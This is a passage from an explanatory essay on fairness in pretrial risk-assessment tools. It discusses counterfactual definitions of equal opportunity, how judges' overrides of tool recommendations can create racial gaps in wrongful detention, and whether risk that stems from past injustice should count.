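In each group, 300 people did not reoffend, and the court had released 180 of them. Equal opportunity therefore holds exactly, with a TPR of 60% in both groups. But 40 people in the minority and 20 in the majority reoffended only because the court detained them. The TPR counts only people who did not reoffend, so it excludes them. Among everyone who would not have reoffended if released, the court released 180 of 260 in the minority (69%) and 180 of 240 in the majority (75%).

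Blandin and Kash therefore define a qualified person by what could have happened. Their definition uses two utilities:

- W is the benefit to the decision subject. An outcome is good for that person if W is at least τ.
- C is the cost to the decision-maker. An outcome is good for the decision-maker if C is at most ρ.

A person is qualified if some available decision rule would give both parties a good outcome. Their version of equal opportunity is

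P(W ≥ τ | qualified, A) = P(W ≥ τ | qualified, B).

For the prisoners, a good outcome is release, and for the judge it is no reoffending, so the qualified people are the safe and backlash types. If decisions don't affect outcomes and D = 1 is always good for the person, the definition reduces to ordinary equal opportunity. No one can observe a prisoner's type, because each prisoner is either released or detained, so estimating the numbers requires an experiment or strong causal assumptions.

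The cut-offs for a good outcome also have to be chosen carefully. When Blandin and Kash compared six classifiers on the German credit data, they counted any outcome except default as good for the applicant. By that measure, a bank that refused everyone would be perfectly fair. The classifiers that cost the lender least were also the fairest between women and men, and Blandin and Kash concluded that no trade-off was necessary. But the lender's costs also depended mostly on defaults, so this agreement is unsurprising.

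### When judges overrule the tool

The derivations attach the error costs to the tool's recommendations, but judges' decisions determine who is jailed. If judges followed the tool equally often in every group, this would matter little, because the two error costs and the cost of a gap would all shrink in proportion, leaving λ unchanged. But if a high-risk label changed 20% more decisions in group A than in group B, both of group A's error costs would be 20% higher, as in the last row of the first table.

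Judges often overrule these tools. New York City's tool recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). Judges followed that advice in about half of nonviolent felony cases and fewer than a third of violent ones. Judges also differ in how often they follow release recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* found that 15% of judges did so less than 40% of the time, while 22% did so more than 70% of the time.

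Overrides can create a gap that the tool didn't have. The share of harmless people whom the court detains is

FPR × h + (1 − FPR) × l,

where h and l are the shares that judges detain among harmless people with high-risk and low-risk labels. Suppose the tool's FPR is 30% in both groups and h is 80% in both, but l is 30% in group A and 20% in group B. The court then detains 45% of harmless people in group A and 38% in group B, although the tool satisfies even the strictest limit. This pattern is realistic. The news site Hell Gate reports from the same New York research that judges departed from the tool more often for Black and Hispanic people. In violent felony cases where it recommended release, they set bail for Black people at a 51% higher rate.

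An override could also correct the tool's mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that this is uncommon. In the American city they studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the few judges who beat the algorithm were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges, while the others tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a poor predictor of misconduct.

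Experiments give the clearest evidence of how a tool affects decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a design that randomizes, case by case, whether the judge sees the tool's recommendation. Judges still make every decision, so the design is practical in a real court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the first such trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges deciding alone. This held for each race and sex. On its own, the tool would have produced more false positives than the judges. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a newer trial in which Utah judges made their first release decision from paper files alone. The researchers obtained the same files, so they have much of the information that earlier studies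 lacked.

The form of the advice also affects judges' decisions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research on Kentucky, where judges already received risk predictions. Adding recommendations changed their bail decisions even though the predictions stayed the same. The meaning of a high-risk label also varies from place to place. Bao and colleagues cite predicted chances of re-arrest ranging from 10% to 42% for people whom various tools call high risk. A limit on recommendations therefore can't guarantee fair treatment. A court that wants to protect harmless defendants should also apply the limit to its own decisions, despite the missing outcomes.

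### Whether past injustice should count as risk

Suppose the costs and outcomes are correct, judges follow the tool, and people in group A actually reoffend more often. The linear limit then permits a gap in error rates, whatever caused the difference in risk. One objection is that the cause matters. If governments confined group A to poor neighborhoods, gave it worse schools and jailed more of its parents, they would now be using the results of their own wrongs to excuse more wrongful detentions. Harmless people in group A had no part in creating the difference, yet they would be wrongly detained more often because of it.

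Bao and colleagues note that contact with the criminal justice system can increase later offending. If it does, detaining more harmless people in group A this year raises the group's risk next year, and the limit then permits a wider gap.

The reply is that a risk is real even when its cause is unjust, and ignoring it can hurt the same group again. In the earlier cancer drug example, minority patients had more side effects because drug trials had neglected them. That was unfair, but treating them as if they had the majority's risk would give some of them a harmful drug. Lenders who ignored a real difference in the chance of repayment would leave more borrowers in default. Withholding information can also hurt disadvantaged groups. Ben-Porat and colleagues cite research by the economists Doleac and Hansen, which found that laws stopping employers from seeing applicants' criminal records reduced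 the chances of employment for minorities who already faced discrimination.

This reply, like the case against error-rate parity, is strongest when the recommendation is meant to help the person it is about. It is weaker in court, where detention protects other people, though many of them belong to the defendant's group.

A compromise is to let only part of the difference in risk count as an excuse. If u is the part that injustice caused, the limit becomes

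FPR(A) − FPR(B) ≤ λ × (p(A) − p(B) − u).

In the court example, the difference is 8 points. If injustice caused 5 of them, λ = 2 permits a gap of 6 points instead of 16. To comply in a way that helps group A, the court would have to release about 17 people at 70% risk, about 12 of whom would reoffend and about 5 would not. Someone who accepts the objection has to be willing to impose the harm of those new crimes on the victims. They also have to put a number on u, which requires knowing how much group A would have offended under a fairer history, and no dataset can show that.

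Changing what happens to people labeled high-risk may work better than adjusting the limit. For people likely to miss court, Bao and colleagues suggest free childcare at the courthouse, help with transport and text message reminders. If a high-risk label led to a reminder instead of jail, a false positive would do almost no harm to the person wrongly labeled.
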